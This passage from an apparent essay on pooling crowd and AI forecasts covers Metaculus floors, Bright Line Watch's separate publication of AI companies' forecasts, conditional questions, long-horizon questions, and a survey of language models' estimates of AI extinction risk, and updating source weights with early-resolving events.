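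The crowd's 0.1% may itself be a floor, since Metaculus accepts nothing lower. The log pool's 0.72% would then be too high.

For decisions, it is better to collect the uncapped forecast and allow for mistakes explicitly. Suppose the importer thinks that 2% of a source's near-zero forecasts come from misreading the question, and that the event happens in 10% of those cases. A forecast of 0.1% then becomes about 0.3%. The adjusted figure is still a guess, but it depends on how often the source makes mistakes, which the importer can estimate from ordinary questions.

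### Publishing the forecasts separately

The importer could also keep the forecasts separate, as Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) does with forecasts of threats to American democracy. On the 26 questions still open for 2025–2026, the correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median of three AI companies' forecasts (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) was only 0.30. Much of the disagreement was about whether events that had already happened met the resolution criteria.

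| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Metaculus averaged with the AI median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | 53% |
| Agency gives a $100 million benefit to a firm after $1 million in spending linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | 53% |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | 32% |

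On the first two questions, the AI companies had found events that met the criteria, and Metaculus resolved both as Yes. In a third such case, Metaculus annulled the question, which was badly worded. On the law against silencing critics and three other questions, Bright Line Watch judged that the AI companies' evidence wasn't enough. In every case, reading the reasons behind the forecasts was more useful than averaging them; a pooled 53%, for example, would have hidden that the event had already happened.

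None of the events in the 2027–2028 questions could have happened yet. The correlation for these questions was 0.88, but eight of them had gaps of 20 points or more. Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the AI companies gave 11% to 17%. The AI companies disagreed with each other, partly about which history was relevant. For example, the base rate of prosecutions of political opponents is very different for the decades since Watergate than for 2025–2026. No fact can settle which period the next two years will resemble, but a reader who sees the disagreement can make that judgment.

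Forecasts can differ because they cover different time periods, so the periods need checking before a gap is interpreted. Bright Line Watch converts its Metaculus forecasts to the risk per 100 days, assuming the risk is constant over time, so that forecasts made in January and August are comparable. By the same method, a 5% chance over ten years is about 0.5% a year. If the AI system's 5% covered a decade and the crowd's 0.1% a single year, the gap would shrink from a factor of 50 to a factor of 5, and no source would exceed the importer's threshold.

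Separate forecasts suit a platform whose readers act at different probabilities. Anyone who would act at 0.05% should act on either forecast, anyone who needs 10% should wait, and only those in between need to look into the disagreement. A single number is better when the forecasts are close, when a decision has to be automatic, or when readers would otherwise pick whichever forecast suits them. The importer still weights the sources implicitly, because going without the contract means giving the AI system's 5% less than an 18% chance of being right.

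### Conditional questions

Splitting a rare event into steps can show where the sources disagree. Suppose the crowd and the AI system both put the chance of serious storm damage to a port at 10%, but the crowd thinks such damage would close the port for a year 1% of the time, and the AI system thinks 50%. Their forecasts for a year-long closure from storm damage are then 0.1% and 5%. They disagree only about repair times, which a harbor engineer may be able to settle.

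The second step is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. AI systems may be worse at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AI systems are still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but that they expect gradual improvement. A new benchmark is a few months away.

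Bright Line Watch's conditional forecasts show how this can go wrong. It asked experts, Preseen and FutureSearch to assume that an event had occurred and estimate what would follow. In one written rationale, FutureSearch's system failed to make that assumption. The experts may have made the same mistake, but they gave no reasons that could be checked. They gave a 27% chance that a losing candidate who refused to concede would keep the winner from taking office on time. Bright Line Watch considers even this too high, because experts tend to be pessimistic, but it has no past conditional forecasts to correct them with.

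A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. If insurers stop covering the port, a closure is more likely, but mainly because insurers leave when they see danger. Persuading them to stay wouldn't repair the sea wall. Alexander describes a way to test AI systems on causal questions using Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike with a real port, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times.

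### Questions decades away

AI systems have earned their reputation on questions with short horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The company may have a commercial interest in making this point, but it holds regardless, since a question about 2050 can't have resolved yet.

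Even for people, a good short-term record is weak evidence of good long-term judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. The importer therefore has no good reason to apply a weight fitted on monthly questions to a question about the next 30 years.

Pooling can't help when every source is wrong in the same direction. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. AI solved one in September. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

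The largest comparison of people and models on a long-range question is Kauk's (2026) *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, using the wording of an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
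|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' median risk estimate is twice the researchers', but the models' mean estimate is lower than the researchers'. Averaging the two groups gives 7.5% with medians and 13.2% with means, so the choice between medians and means matters even before anyone chooses a pooling rule.

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Pooling them with the survey would partly count the survey twice. The models' answers also rose with price, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. How the question is asked may matter too. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raises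 the possibility that experts who put the risk at 2% could have ended up at 1 in 50,000 if the survey had asked differently. The importer can ask each source for a percentage and, separately, for "1 in how many", and treat a large difference as a sign that the number is unreliable.

A more promising approach is to look for earlier events that would help show which source is right. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed "conditional trees", a way of finding such events by interviewing people about a long-term risk. In the importer's case, the event could be the port closing a berth for emergency repairs by March. Suppose the AI system gives this 60% and the crowd 5%. If the berth closes, equal weights in a linear pool should shift to 92% on the AI system and 8% on the crowd. If it doesn't, the AI system's weight should fall to 30%, and its 5% forecast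 for the original event should come down too.
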